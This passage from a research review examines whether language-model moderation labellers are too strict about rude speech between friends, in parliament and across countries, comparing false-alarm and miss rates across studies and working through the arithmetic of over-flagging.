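The main reply to these arguments is that a labeller's job is to answer the question it is given. If a moderator asks whether Icelanders accept a remark between close friends, and most do, the correct answer is yes. A model that answers no because Icelanders ought to object has failed at the task, even if its own standard is better. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced an early model of moral judgement called Delphi, distinguishes "people think abandoning babies is bad", which describes a belief,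 from "abandoning babies is bad", which tells people how to behave.

*Reading the Room* (2026) defines a group's norms by what its members actually punish, so a competent model should be able to learn any community's norms, even arbitrary ones unrelated to its training data. On this view, a model makes an error if its answer describes a morally better norm than the one the group enforces.

Models do mix the two questions. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) found that models' answers shift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal. Amin and colleagues observed a related problem, which they call criterion drift, in models allowed to reason at length. Qwen3 32B was asked what share of non-binary people would find a comment containing "MEN ARE TRASH" toxic. It reasoned that the comment didn't target non-binary people and answered 42%, but the real figure was 89%. The model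 had replaced the group's view with its own rule, which was too lenient in this case.

Some models distinguish fairly well between what is likely to happen and what should happen. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) gave six models descriptions of 697 pairs of people with identical qualifications but different demographic backgrounds. They asked who was likely to get the better outcome and, separately, who should. Their score compares how often a model treats the pair equally when it decides with how often it does so when it predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly separated the questions, scoring 0.55. GPT-5.5 barely distinguished them, scoring 0.02, and got them the wrong way round when told to choose one person, scoring −0.14. Content moderation was one of the six subject areas, but the questions compared how two people would be treated, not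 whether a remark was acceptable. The results still suggest that models can avoid confusing a norm with an ideal.

A model's substitute standard may also be no better than the one it replaces. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, four models rated everyday behaviour without being told which country to consider. Three models' ratings were closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth, the United States was second closest. A model that overrules Icelanders may therefore be applying its estimate of American norms, which have no special moral authority in Iceland.

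The reply is compatible with two of the arguments. Correcting for unrepresentative annotators makes a report of local norms more accurate. The views of an insulted minority are also part of the facts, and a model can report that most people accept a slur while most of the people it refers to object. The argument from human rights instead concerns what a platform should do once it knows the local norm.

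A platform that removes comments automatically can't leave that decision for later, so it needs to ask the model both whether people accept the remark in that setting and whether the remark breaks the platform's rules. For the slur, both answers may be yes, and the platform can then remove it knowing that people in that setting accept it. If the model answers no to the first question just because the remark contains a slur, the platform won't know that its rules conflict with local opinion.

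## What people accept among friends, in parliament and across countries

All of these explanations assume that people tolerate rude remarks between friends and in parliamentary debate, and that the limits vary by country. Decent evidence shows that friends tolerate mild teasing, but the evidence on harsher language is much thinner. Studies of parliament mostly record what presiding officers punish, which may not match what the public finds unacceptable. Views on acceptable speech do differ between countries, but they differ far more among people in the same country.

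### Friends and strangers

Jurgens, Seth and colleagues (2023), in *Your spouse needs professional help*, measured how much the acceptability of a message depends on the relationship between speaker and listener. They collected 12,236 judgements of English messages across 49 relationships, from best friend to landlord. Raters first decided whether someone in that relationship would plausibly send the message, which excluded cases such as a doctor asking a patient to cook a hamburger. If the message was plausible, they judged whether the listener would feel offended or uncomfortable.

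The raters thought "you are so dumb" was probably a joke between best friends or siblings, but inappropriate in many other relationships. They also often objected to "you made a mistake there" when the listener had higher status than the speaker, although none of the words are rude.

This supports the basic assumption about friends, but only for mild remarks. The five raters, who also wrote the paper, skipped messages they considered offensive in every relationship. Perspective API, at a cut-off of 0.7, flagged only about 10% of the cases they called inappropriate. Most of the collection is therefore awkward or presumptuous rather than toxic. For example, "So how was the date last night bro" is fine from a friend but not from an employee to a boss.

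Jurgens and colleagues also trained a model on these judgements and applied it to 47,801 lines of film dialogue. Of the lines it classified as appropriate for the speakers' relationship, it classified about 19% as inappropriate for some other relationship. That figure may be too high, because the model labelled about 10% more cases inappropriate than the raters did on test messages. Film dialogue may also be more dramatic than ordinary talk.

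Describing the situation can also change how people judge a remark. In *Toximatics*, Das and Balke (2024) had a language model write situations for thousands of remarks, some meant to make a harmless remark toxic and others to make a toxic one harmless. Ten American crowd workers then rated each remark from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would sound in that situation. Even "You're so lucky to be able to work from home and have more flexibility" can be hurtful in some situations.

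The dataset has 19,800 pairs of remark and situation, but the researchers designed the situations to change how the remarks were judged, so it doesn't show how often real situations do. They also left out the most toxic remarks, which are presumably the hardest to excuse. Where they started from an existing dataset, the original toxicity scores came from different raters, so some of the change in judgement may be due to the raters rather than the situation.

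People may also forgive a remark that they still consider rude. In an experiment in *I and My Friends are Good People*, whether the other person was a friend or a stranger explained about 4% of the variation in how uncivil an act seemed and about 11% of the variation in how likely the victim was to forgive it. Someone asked whether a remark is "acceptable" between friends could be judging either how rude it is or whether it would be forgiven.

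The most direct evidence about offensive jokes comes from pupils in Scotland. In *Sexual harassment in secondary school*, some pupils considered sexual jokes, or calling someone gay, acceptable with a friend who was used to it, but not with someone whose reaction they couldn't predict. Two groups of boys thought such jokes were more acceptable in PlayStation chat among trusted friends because it was private, though they recognised that the same jokes could offend people in public. This evidence comes from a few discussion groups, and the boys may have told such jokes themselves, which would give them a reason to see the jokes as harmless.

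Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that what is appropriate depends on the situation, people's roles and their culture. Among strangers, it follows norms that a large group maintains through habits of approval and disapproval, and that no individual can change alone. Among friends and family, it depends on their history together, and one person can do a lot to change what is appropriate between them.

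Friendship doesn't remove every limit, though. A man may joke about his own father, but a friend who agrees too strongly has probably gone too far.

If this is right, whether a comment is "acceptable between close friends" depends on the friends. Two friends who have called each other donkeys for twenty years have their own rule, and a labeller who sees one comment can't know it. The labeller has to imagine a typical friendship, and labellers may imagine quite different ones.

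### In parliament

Parliaments have formal rules about insults. In the German Bundestag, the president of the session can issue a call to order, a reprimand that names the offending member. Smirnova, Dan and Mayr (2026), in *Analysing Calls to Order in German Parliamentary Debates*, searched the transcripts from 1949 to 2021 for the standard phrases and found calls to order in 558 of 958,098 contributions. Excluding the presidents' own contributions, which make up 42% of the total, there was roughly one call for every 1,000 contributions.

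The researchers then classified the causes by hand. The counts add up to more than 558, presumably because some contributions had more than one cause.

| Cause of the call to order | Number |
|---|---|
| Insult to an individual | 344 |
| Other remark that was not a direct insult | 120 |
| Insult to a group, party, event or action | 106 |
| Remark missing from the transcript | 48 |
| Non-verbal conduct | 13 |

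Parliamentary presidents mainly punish personal insults. A model that rejects an insult in a parliamentary speech may therefore be correct under parliament's rules, even if many people would accept the insult.

Members of parliament can receive a call to order without using rude words. One received it for saying "The Oder-Neisse border is the border of peace", a contested political statement about Germany's post-war border with Poland. A model that detected only toxic wording would miss this case.

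The counts are a poor guide to what members tolerate. Heckling is common enough in parliaments for researchers to study it separately, and *Open Political Corpora* (2025) distinguishes these interjections from the president's formal response to a breach of order. One president told the Bundestag that a call to order was possible only for interjections the president had personally heard. Presidents issued no calls to order for insulting an individual in three consecutive parliamentary terms, from 2005 to 2017. Members may have been more polite in those years, or presidents more relaxed.

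Different presiding officers tended to punish different causes, parties and individuals, and Smirnova and colleagues conclude that the decision is partly subjective. Opposition members received 460 calls to order and members of the governing coalition 123. The opposition may have behaved worse, the chair may have been less tolerant of them, or both.

The strongest association was between the president and the particular member called to order, at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. This probably overstates favouritism, because a president can call to order only people who sit in parliament at the same time, and the measure tends to be high when there are many names and few calls to order for each.

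There is less evidence from elsewhere. Smirnova and colleagues cite an Austrian study that predicted calls to order from the negativity of the language and was right 75.3% of the time. They also cite research on how gender and topic influence interruptions in US congressional hearings, but it did not examine whether anyone found the interruptions acceptable.

*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) analyses 13.8 million tweets by parliamentarians in 26 countries, not speeches in the chamber. A language model labelled the tweets, so the results can't be used as an independent check on whether models are too strict. A rise in incivility among politicians also wouldn't show that voters accept it.

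None of these studies asked the public what is proper in parliament. "Acceptable in parliament" could mean that the president would allow a remark, that other members would tolerate it, or that the public thinks a politician should speak that way. If a member calls a minister an absolute donkey, for example, the president may call the member to order, the member's own party may cheer, and voters may be divided. *Understanding Civility* similarly distinguishes politeness norms that people enforce informally from those that an institution has written into its rules.

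People who hold the same views will still give different answers if a survey question doesn't specify which standard to judge by. Suppose the president would allow 90 of 100 remarks, while the public considers 60 of them proper. Two volunteers who both know this will disagree on at least 30 remarks if one answers by what the president would allow and the other by public opinion. This may be one reason the Icelandic volunteers agreed least with each other about parliamentary speeches.

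### Between countries

Two large surveys compare countries. The first, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate online comments from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". On a scale from 0 to 4, average ratings were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and a group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80).

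Most pairs of regions differed by more than chance would explain, but the differences were modest. The highest and lowest regional averages were only about 0.3 standard deviations apart, so ratings from different regions overlapped heavily. Giving half the participants a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the regional differences in that group but did not remove them.

The participants also answered a questionnaire about their moral values. Regional differences in two values, care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual degradation), accounted for part of the regional difference in ratings. However, a person's own values predicted their ratings more reliably than the national average did. Someone whose care score was one point above their country's average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, while the country's average score had no statistically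 significant effect.

All the comments were in English, and all the participants reported reading and writing it well. These participants are probably more alike than the general populations of their countries, so the true differences between countries could be larger.

The second is the survey of 90 societies that researchers also used to test how well models capture cultural variation. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) asked participants to rate how appropriate 15 behaviours would be in settings such as a funeral, a job interview, a bus and a party. The behaviours included cursing, arguing and shouting in anger.

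Societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty and purity were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but less permissive about behaviour that was inconsiderate in a particular situation. A coarse joke between friends in private is vulgar but disturbs nobody else, so by this pattern these societies should be the most tolerant of it. The survey didn't test this directly, since none of its ten situations was a private conversation. Its participants were also young, averaging 27, and more than half were students.

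Norms also change over time. In the 26 societies with data from twenty years earlier, they had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. Barksdale, in *We're getting more tolerant*, explains that people may now object to vulgarity because it makes others uncomfortable, whereas they once saw it as embarrassing for the person responsible. Old reference labels could therefore be too strict about some behaviours and too lenient about others.

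### What a culture-blind label misses

When raters come mostly from one culture, their labels can overlook what another culture finds harmful. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) estimates how often this happens in existing safety datasets, including the one from Davani and colleagues. It divides countries into four groups by whether people's values are more traditional or secular and whether those values emphasise survival or self-expression, then counts the items that only one group would consider unsafe.

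For each group, they calculated the probability H that a majority would call an item unsafe. If k of a group's n raters called it unsafe, H is the probability that a variable with a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution exceeds 0.5. They multiplied H for one group by (1 − H) for each of the others, and counted the item as culturally sensitive if the product was above 0.5.

In one example, five out of five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries considered a comment attacking the Catholic Church offensive, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. If these were the only two groups, the calculation would be:

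0.984 × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.98

In most of the datasets, about 10% of all the items examined met the criterion. At a stricter cut-off of 0.7, the share fell to about 3%. The paper's conclusion incorrectly describes the 10% as a share of the unsafe items.

Some of these cases are probably due to chance. Suppose a third of people in each of two groups would call an item unsafe, and three people from each group rate it. The method would still class the item as culturally sensitive about 19% of the time. Small panels can't be the whole explanation, though, because one dataset averaged 52 raters per item, split between two groups, and its rate was 13.1%.

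Saakyan and colleagues measured only errors of leniency. If a dataset leaves out the one group that objects to an item, it labels the item safe, and a model that follows this label misses something that the group considers harmful. A model would be too strict in the opposite case, if it rejected an item that one group accepts and the others reject. That error matters more to a community that is more tolerant than most, but the method doesn't count it, so we can't tell from the 10% which error is more common.

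### Disagreement within a country

A person's country is a weak predictor of how strictly they rate comments. In the data from Davani and colleagues, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Country and region together therefore explain only about 8% of the differences between raters. The share for individuals may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose half of the comments for being likely to divide people.

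*DIASAFETY-CC* (Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, 2025) also reports substantial disagreement within countries. Three Nigerians and three Indians used the same guidelines to label 1,095 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.19 among the Nigerians and 0.42 among the Indians. The groups are tiny, and kappa tends to be low when one label dominates, as "unsafe" did here.

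Disagreement among people limits how well any human or model labeller can score. Suppose 80% of people reject each remark in one half of a set, and 20% reject each remark in the other half. Two people chosen at random agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so their kappa is 0.36. A perfect labeller, which always gives the majority's view, agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, for a kappa of 0.6.

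That is the square root of 0.36. More generally, if two typical members of a community agree with a kappa of κ, then √κ is the highest kappa a labeller can be expected to reach against one member's labels without information about that person.

| Raters and material | Agreement between people | Highest expected kappa against one person |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerians, chatbot replies (Ajayi and colleagues) | 0.19 | 0.44 |
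| Indians, chatbot replies (Ajayi and colleagues) | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Two researchers, messages in named relationships (Jurgens and colleagues) | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| American crowd workers, remarks in described situations (Das and Balke) | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The limits are approximate because the studies used slightly different measures of agreement and some had very few raters. For the Icelandic question about close friends, the limit would be about 0.66, well above the model's 0.36, but it is based on a very imprecise estimate of human agreement.

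Collecting more labels for each remark helps. In the example with the 80% and 20% shares, a majority vote of five people would raise the perfect labeller's expected kappa from 0.6 to 0.88. Extra labels help much less when a community is almost evenly split on a remark.

People sometimes disagree about a message because they read it differently, rather than because they have different standards. The two researchers in the table reviewed their disagreements and found that many started this way. After they settled what each message meant and revised their answers, their agreement rose from 0.46 to 0.92. They may also have persuaded each other, so 0.92 probably overstates how much people agree once the meaning is clear.

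Disagreement among people can't by itself explain a high false alarm rate for speech between friends. Suppose 30% of people object to each of 100 friendly insults. A labeller that reports the majority's view will accept all 100. If it is scored against one person's answers, it will have about 30 misses and no false alarms, so it will look too lenient.

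## Whether models err towards strictness

It makes sense to blame alignment training for over-strict labels only if the labels are too strict. Studies that count errors in both directions have mixed results. Some aligned models have called more than half of harmless tweets hateful, while others have missed most of the offensive ones. Most models would probably flag more public comments than people do, but this is partly because harmful comments are rare. Hardly any of the evidence concerns private speech.

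### Three models, two directions

In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) looked for social-desirability bias in models that label text. The term comes from survey research, where it means the tendency to give answers that others will approve of instead of accurate ones. This bias could make a model withhold an unpleasant label such as "hate speech", or apply it too readily because condemnation seems the safe answer.

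The test used three small open models, Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct, each with about 7 billion parameters. All three date from 2023 or 2024, so the results are not a guide to current models. The models labelled tweets for hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony. With the basic prompt, they had to choose one label from a list without definitions.

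Mistral and Qwen were far too strict about hate speech. Mistral labelled 60.4% of the non-hateful tweets as hateful and missed only 5.1% of the hateful ones, while Qwen mislabelled 53.3% and missed only 6.5%. Zephyr was far too lenient about offensive language, missing 72.9% of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagging 3.1% of the others.

Strictness depended on the task as well as the model. When the task was to detect offensive language, Mistral's false alarm rate fell to 17% and it missed 31% of the offensive tweets, while Qwen's false alarm rate fell to 18% and it missed 26%. A model can therefore be very strict about one kind of harmful speech and fairly lenient about another.

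On abortion, all three models leaned towards the neutral label. People marked 67.5% of the 280 tweets as opposing abortion, but Mistral and Qwen gave that label to only 43.9% and Zephyr to 27.9%. This looks more like a tendency to avoid strong labels than a tendency to condemn.

Kotte also tried three other prompts. One described the model as "deeply committed to safety, fairness, and avoiding harm", another described it as a mere text-classification function, and the third let it reason briefly before answering. The safety prompt slightly lowered the share of tweets that each of the three models called hateful, for example from 75.2% to 70.0% for Mistral. It should have raised that share if a safety-minded persona were making the models strict. No prompt brought the share below 65% for Mistral or Qwen, although people had called only 43% of the tweets hateful.

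Kotte describes Zephyr as heavily trained on preference comparisons, yet it was the most lenient of the three models. This doesn't fit well with the view that training on raters' preferences makes models strict. But the models also differ in base model, training data and training method, so the comparison can't show what caused the errors. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) are similarly cautious in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*. They attribute differences between models in detecting hate speech to "censorship-as-deployed", not to safety alignment in isolation.

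### When the errors cancel

On hate speech, Zephyr seemed to get the total exactly right. It called 43.0% of the tweets hateful, the same share as people did. The sample contained 500 tweets, of which people considered 215 hateful and 285 harmless. Zephyr missed about 68 of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the harmless ones, so it flagged

215 − 68 + 68 = 215

Nearly a third of the tweets Zephyr flagged were harmless, but a researcher who checked only the total would conclude that it was unbiased. Letting Zephyr reason first reduced the misses to about 43 and the false alarms to about 63, but made its estimate of the total less accurate, raising it to 47%.

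The same problem appears in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested a toxicity model on 4,000 news comments and concluded from its 118 false alarms and 120 misses that the model was neither too strict nor too lenient. But people called only 316 of the comments toxic, so the model wrongly flagged 3% of the non-toxic comments and missed 38% of the toxic ones. Similarly, when Yue made Gemma, Granite and Llama flag as many comments as people did, the models caught only 31% to 36% of the toxic ones.

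Whether errors cancel depends on how common harmful speech is. Let f be the false alarm rate, m the miss rate and p the share of texts that people consider harmful. The model flags more texts than people do if

f × (1 − p) > m × p

False alarms and misses are equal in number when the share of harmful texts, p, is f / (f + m), the break-even share. If harmful texts are rarer than this, the model flags too many. For Zephyr on hate speech, the break-even share is 0.239 / (0.239 + 0.316), or 43%, which is also the share in the sample. On a forum where only 5% of posts are hateful, a model with the same error rates would flag 26% of posts, about five times the true share.

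Whether a model counts as too strict depends on the measure. *Safety-Flag* (2026) subtracts the miss rate from the false alarm rate, so a positive score means a model flags too much. By this measure, Claude Haiku 5.5 was too lenient on the news comments in Yue's study, scoring 19 − 35 = −16 points, yet it flagged about three times as many comments as people did. A person whose harmless comment might be removed cares about the false alarm rate, while a researcher measuring how toxic a forum is cares about the total number flagged.

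### Other languages and newer models

In the Korean study *From Ground Trust to Truth*, Yu, Yun and colleagues (2025) labelled 9.28 million comments on political news from 2024. They prompted three Korean language models in five ways and took the majority vote, which classified 83% of the comments as offensive. A second method, which used five older-style classifiers trained on human-labelled comments, classified 62% as offensive.

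The paper argues that over-detection is unlikely to be the only reason for the high figure, because the figure held up across different prompts and methods, but models with a shared bias would also agree with each other. A small human check in the paper's appendix suggests that over-detection was severe. Five university graduates labelled 120 comments, and the published scores imply that they considered 42 offensive and 78 harmless. The prompted models flagged all 42 offensive comments, but also 54 of the 78 harmless ones (69%).

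Alignment training can't explain most of this, because the older-style classifiers, which had no such training, flagged 40 of the same 78 comments. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues balanced the classifiers' training data so that half the examples were offensive. The definition in some of the models' prompts was also broader than the graduates' rule. It covered sarcasm and misleading political claims, while the graduates accepted harsh opinions without profanity unless they targeted a particular person or group.

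Prompt wording also made a large difference in a Dutch study. *LLMs as Annotators* (Zhao, Siro and Hollink, 2026) used 2,090 excerpts from newspapers published between 1890 and 1941, each with a highlighted word such as "primitive" or an old name for an ethnic group. The study used eight prompts to ask GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both from 2024, whether the word was offensive in that excerpt by today's standards.

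Llama wrongly flagged about 45% of the harmless uses and missed 4% of the offensive ones when it was given the full Dutch guidelines and asked only for a label. When a short Dutch question replaced the guidelines, it wrongly flagged 7% and missed 50%. The same kind of change can make one model less strict and another stricter. When the prompts were in English and also asked for an explanation, replacing the guidelines with the short question lowered the share of harmless uses that Llama wrongly flagged from about 22% to 9%, but raised GPT-4o's share from 14% to 29%.

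The wording of a prompt doesn't always matter so much. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, the paper behind the Annenberg School's findings on slurs, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tried ten prompts on 1,000 potentially harmful sentences. Each of four large models gave nearly the same labels whichever prompt it received (alpha above 0.9), while labels differed much more between models. The sentences were blunt statements about groups, which may leave less room for a prompt to change the label than text from an old newspaper does.

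*RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of languages, testing ten models in 28 languages in May 2024. Professional translators adapted toxic passages from Reddit to each language and wrote a harmless continuation for each passage. The models then rated these continuations for several kinds of harm. False alarms ranged from almost none for Llama Guard, a model built for moderation, to about 40% for Gemma 2B. Llama Guard's low rate is weak evidence of good judgment, because a model that rarely reports harm will also rarely raise a false alarm, and its agreement with people on the toxic passages was the second lowest of all the models.

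*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) had a more recent model, GPT-5 mini, relabel 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups. Six older models had written the texts, and people had labelled them. GPT-5 mini called 748 texts hateful that people had called non-hateful, and made the opposite error 270 times. These counts imply a false alarm rate of about 18% and a miss rate of about 7%. In a fresh sample of 900 texts, there were 58 false alarms and 19 misses.

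The table lists error rates from the oldest models to the newest. The last column gives the break-even share, below which the model flags more texts than people do.

| Study | Model and year | Language | Type of speech | False alarms | Misses | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotte | Zephyr 7B, 2023 | English | Tweets, hate speech | 24% | 32% | 43% |
| Kotte | Zephyr 7B, 2023 | English | Tweets, offensive language | 3% | 73% | 4% |
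| Kotte | Mistral 7B, 2024 | English | Tweets, hate speech | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| Kotte | Mistral 7B, 2024 | English | Tweets, offensive language | 17% | 31% | 35% |
| Kotte | Qwen2.5 7B, 2024 | English | Tweets, hate speech | 53% | 7% | 89% |
| Kotte | Qwen2.5 7B, 2024 | English | Tweets, offensive language | 18% | 26% | 41% |
| de Wynter and colleagues | Ten models, 2023–24 | 28 languages | Harmless continuations of Reddit passages | 0–40% | – | – |
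| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o, 2024 (best prompt) | Dutch | Words in old newspapers | 14% | 24% | 38% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, 2024 (full Dutch guidelines) | Dutch | Words in old newspapers | 45% | 4% | 92% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3 70B, 2024 (short Dutch question) | Dutch | Words in old newspapers | 7% | 50% | 12% |
| Yu and colleagues | Three Korean models, 2024–25 | Korean | Comments on political news | 69% | 0% | 100% |
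| Becker and colleagues | GPT-5 mini, 2025 | English | Model-written texts about identity groups | 18% | 7% | 71% |
| Yue | Claude Haiku 5.5, 2026 | English | Comments on news articles | 19% | 35% | 35% |

Only the last three rows include models from 2025 or later; the others show how earlier models behaved. The rates can't be ranked against each other because each study used different texts and a different standard of harm.

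The break-even shares are more informative. People called 7.6% of the comments in the Civil Comments collection toxic. If the error rates in the table held on a similar forum, every model with both rates would flag more comments than people do, except Zephyr on offensive language. This is only a rough guide, because error rates vary between kinds of text.

Flagging too many comments is weak evidence that alignment training makes a model too strict. Any labeller that wrongly flags 10% of harmless comments will flag too many on a forum where 5% are harmful, whether or not it has gone through alignment training. An explanation has to account for why the model's false alarm rate is high, or why its developers didn't set a higher cut-off.

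Over-flagging is still common among recent models, but some come much closer to people's flag rate. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), people flagged 2.4% of a random set of posts and Gemini 3.5 flagged less than 6%. Llama 4 flagged 23.1% with one kind of example in the prompt and 49.2% with another. Even at 23.1%, about nine in ten of its flags must have been false alarms. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 flagged between 22% and 55%, also depending on the examples.

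Small models from 2024 differed just as sharply. *Safety-Flag* reports that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content on average and missed 8% of harmful content. OLMo 2 7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. Some of the test items were harmless texts designed to look dangerous, which probably raised the false alarm rates, but both models faced the same items, so the difference between them doesn't come from the choice of items.

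### Slurs, swearing and subtle harm

Models plausibly make these errors because they react to explicit words. They would then raise false alarms on harmless texts that contain profanity, and miss harm that people express politely or through local references. The evidence for the missed harm is stronger than the evidence for the false alarms.

de Wynter and colleagues found that models were fairly good at detecting insults, violence and sexual content but poor at detecting bias, attacks on identity and microaggressions, which are subtle slights such as "where are you really from?" Human labellers agreed with each other about equally well on all of these categories, so the subtle ones were not simply harder to judge. The models also tended to rate a text as either harmless or explicitly harmful, and seldom used the middle of the scale for content that is harmful only in context.

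The dataset includes 50 to 100 culture-specific passages for most languages, which native speakers wrote by hand or took from similar datasets. The hand-written passages had to contain no profanity, be hard to translate into English and be likely to produce something offensive to a native speaker. In Thailand, for example, a neutral question about the role of a monarch can lead to a sensitive answer. A list of toxic words caught about 24% of the toxic passages overall, and its rate was about 8 points lower on the culture-specific passages than on the translated ones. A model that relied on explicit words would miss most of the toxic passages.

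Other studies found similar misses. The comments that the model in *Beyond Accuracy* missed were indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context, and OLMo 2 missed an exclusionary statement that contained no slur. The models that labelled Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian comments also missed over a third of the toxic ones when they had no description of the video. The Korean models were an exception and missed none of the 42 offensive comments, but that may only be because they flagged almost everything.

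Slurs and words for groups seem to matter more for false alarms than ordinary swearing does. Fasching and Lelkes tested seven moderation systems, including Perspective API and several large models from 2024, on more than 1.3 million template-built sentences covering 125 groups. Nobody labelled the sentences by hand, so there are no error rates, but some of the sentences praised a group and were harmless by design. Most systems gave these sentences an average hate score below 0.02 out of 1 when the name of the group wasn't a slur.

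A slur greatly changed how some systems scored a sentence. Sentences that praised Black people but used a slur for them scored between 0.86 and 1.00 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and between 0.02 and 0.14 with OpenAI's moderation service. Many people would object to the slur even in praise, so Claude's scores aren't clearly wrong. A group name that isn't a slur could have the same effect. Sentences praising members of the Ku Klux Klan scored above 0.99 with Mistral's moderation service and 0.03 with OpenAI's.

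The Dutch results also suggest that the models react to individual words. Both often flagged "primitive" when it described the state of a plantation and "headhunter" when it was the name of a type of knife. GPT-4o marked more uses as offensive than people did for 44 of the 88 words, and Llama did so for 52. But both models were less likely than people to object to some figurative uses, such as calling a small institution a "Lilliputian".

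Several findings don't fit the idea that profanity causes the false alarms. The Korean comments that only the prompted models labelled offensive often contained no explicit profanity. In one, the commenter asked how politicians could talk about fairness while rejecting an investigation that 70% of the public wanted. Zhang and colleagues list inoffensive texts with positive or event-related wording that at least one model flagged. In Kotte's study, Mistral and Qwen wrongly flagged about three times as large a share of harmless tweets when detecting hate speech as when detecting offensive language.

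There is some evidence that models do err towards strictness. Becker and colleagues note that texts written in response to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, contained profanity even when they weren't hateful. They suggest that detectors may mistake such texts for hate speech, which could explain some of GPT-5 mini's 748 false alarms, but they didn't count how many of those false alarms contained swearing. Comparing false alarm rates for harmless texts with and without swear words would be more useful here than another overall score.

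If slurs and group names cause most false alarms, a model may usually accept "you absolute donkey" between friends but wrongly reject a joke they make about their own ethnicity. If swearing causes most of them, the model will reject much more of what friends say to each other.

### What public speech says about private speech

The error rates in the table come from public posts, old newspapers, and texts written by models or professional translators. None of these studies used private messages or judgements of whether a remark was acceptable between particular people. The Dutch study comes closest, because its question was whether a word was offensive in its context, but that context was a newspaper and the standard was today's public opinion. Of the studies that put acceptability questions to a model, only the Icelandic one has a question about close friends, and it doesn't report whether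 the model's errors were too strict or too lenient.

The claim that alignment training makes models too strict concerns remarks that are toxic in their wording but acceptable between friends. In a dataset of public speech, people label such remarks toxic, so a model that flags them is scored as correct. The false alarm rate is calculated only from remarks that people labelled harmless, so it leaves out the remarks the claim is about and is limited as evidence for or against it.

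Suppose that 60 out of 100 remarks are inoffensive and acceptable between friends. The other 40 are offensive in their wording, but friends would accept 25 of them, so 85 are acceptable in total. If a website treats "offensive" as "unacceptable between friends", its false alarm rate for friends is the share of those 85 that the model labels offensive. The table applies Kotte's error rates for offensive language, assuming that the offensive remarks the model misses are spread evenly over the 40.

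| Labeller | False alarms on inoffensive remarks | False alarms on remarks friends accept |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect at spotting offensive wording | 0% | 29% |
| Mistral | 17% | 32% |
| Zephyr | 3% | 10% |

The perfect labeller never wrongly calls a remark offensive, but it rejects 25 of the 85 remarks that friends accept. Zephyr does best with friends because it misses most offensive language. A model can therefore do well on public speech and still be strict between friends, or be tolerant because it detects offensive language poorly.

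These figures are based on the assumption that the model judges comments between friends as strictly as any others. That assumption is probably too pessimistic when the prompt states the setting, since GPT-4o mini rated many Icelandic comments as toxic but few as unfit to say to a friend.

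## What over-strict labels cost in culture-specific moderation

A website that follows local norms has to leave up rude remarks that its users accept. Because harmful comments are rare on most sites, even a modest false alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones.

### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose people post 1,000,000 informal comments, 5% of them break the local norm, and the labeller catches 90% of those.

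| False alarm rate | Violations caught | Harmless comments flagged | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45,000 | 95,000 | 140,000 | 32% |
| 2% | 45,000 | 19,000 | 64,000 | 70% |

The labeller catches the same violations in both rows, but the higher rate adds 76,000 wrong flags. If moderators spend 30 seconds on each flag, they work about 630 extra hours. If the site removes flagged comments automatically, it removes 76,000 more acceptable comments.

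The problem gets worse quickly as violations become rarer. With false alarm rate f, miss rate m and a share p of comments that break the norm:

wrong flags per right flag = f × (1 − p) / ((1 − m) × p)

At a 10% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, the labeller wrongly flags 0.4 harmless comments for every violation it catches when 20% of comments break the norm, 2.1 when 5% do and 11 when 1% do. The ratio rises, even though the error rates stay the same, because there are far fewer violations to catch and slightly more harmless comments to flag by mistake.

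A tolerant norm makes violations rarer even if people write the same things. In a community that accepts 40,000 of the 50,000 comments the original community rejected, the labeller with the 2% rate would still flag the same 64,000 comments. If its misses are spread evenly, only 9,000 of those flags would be correct. The share of correct flags would fall from 70% to 14%.

These averages apply to each user only if everyone is equally likely to be flagged. At a 2% rate, someone who writes 20 harmless comments a week has a 33% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if the errors are independent. If the rate is instead 11% for the tenth of users who write in a particular style and 1% for everyone else, the average is still 2%, but the weekly chance is 90% for that tenth and 18% for the others.

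### Reclaimed slurs

Such errors could be concentrated in reclaimed slurs, for example, which members of an insulted group use among themselves with pride or affection. As with friendly insults, the same word can be warm or hostile depending on who says it to whom.

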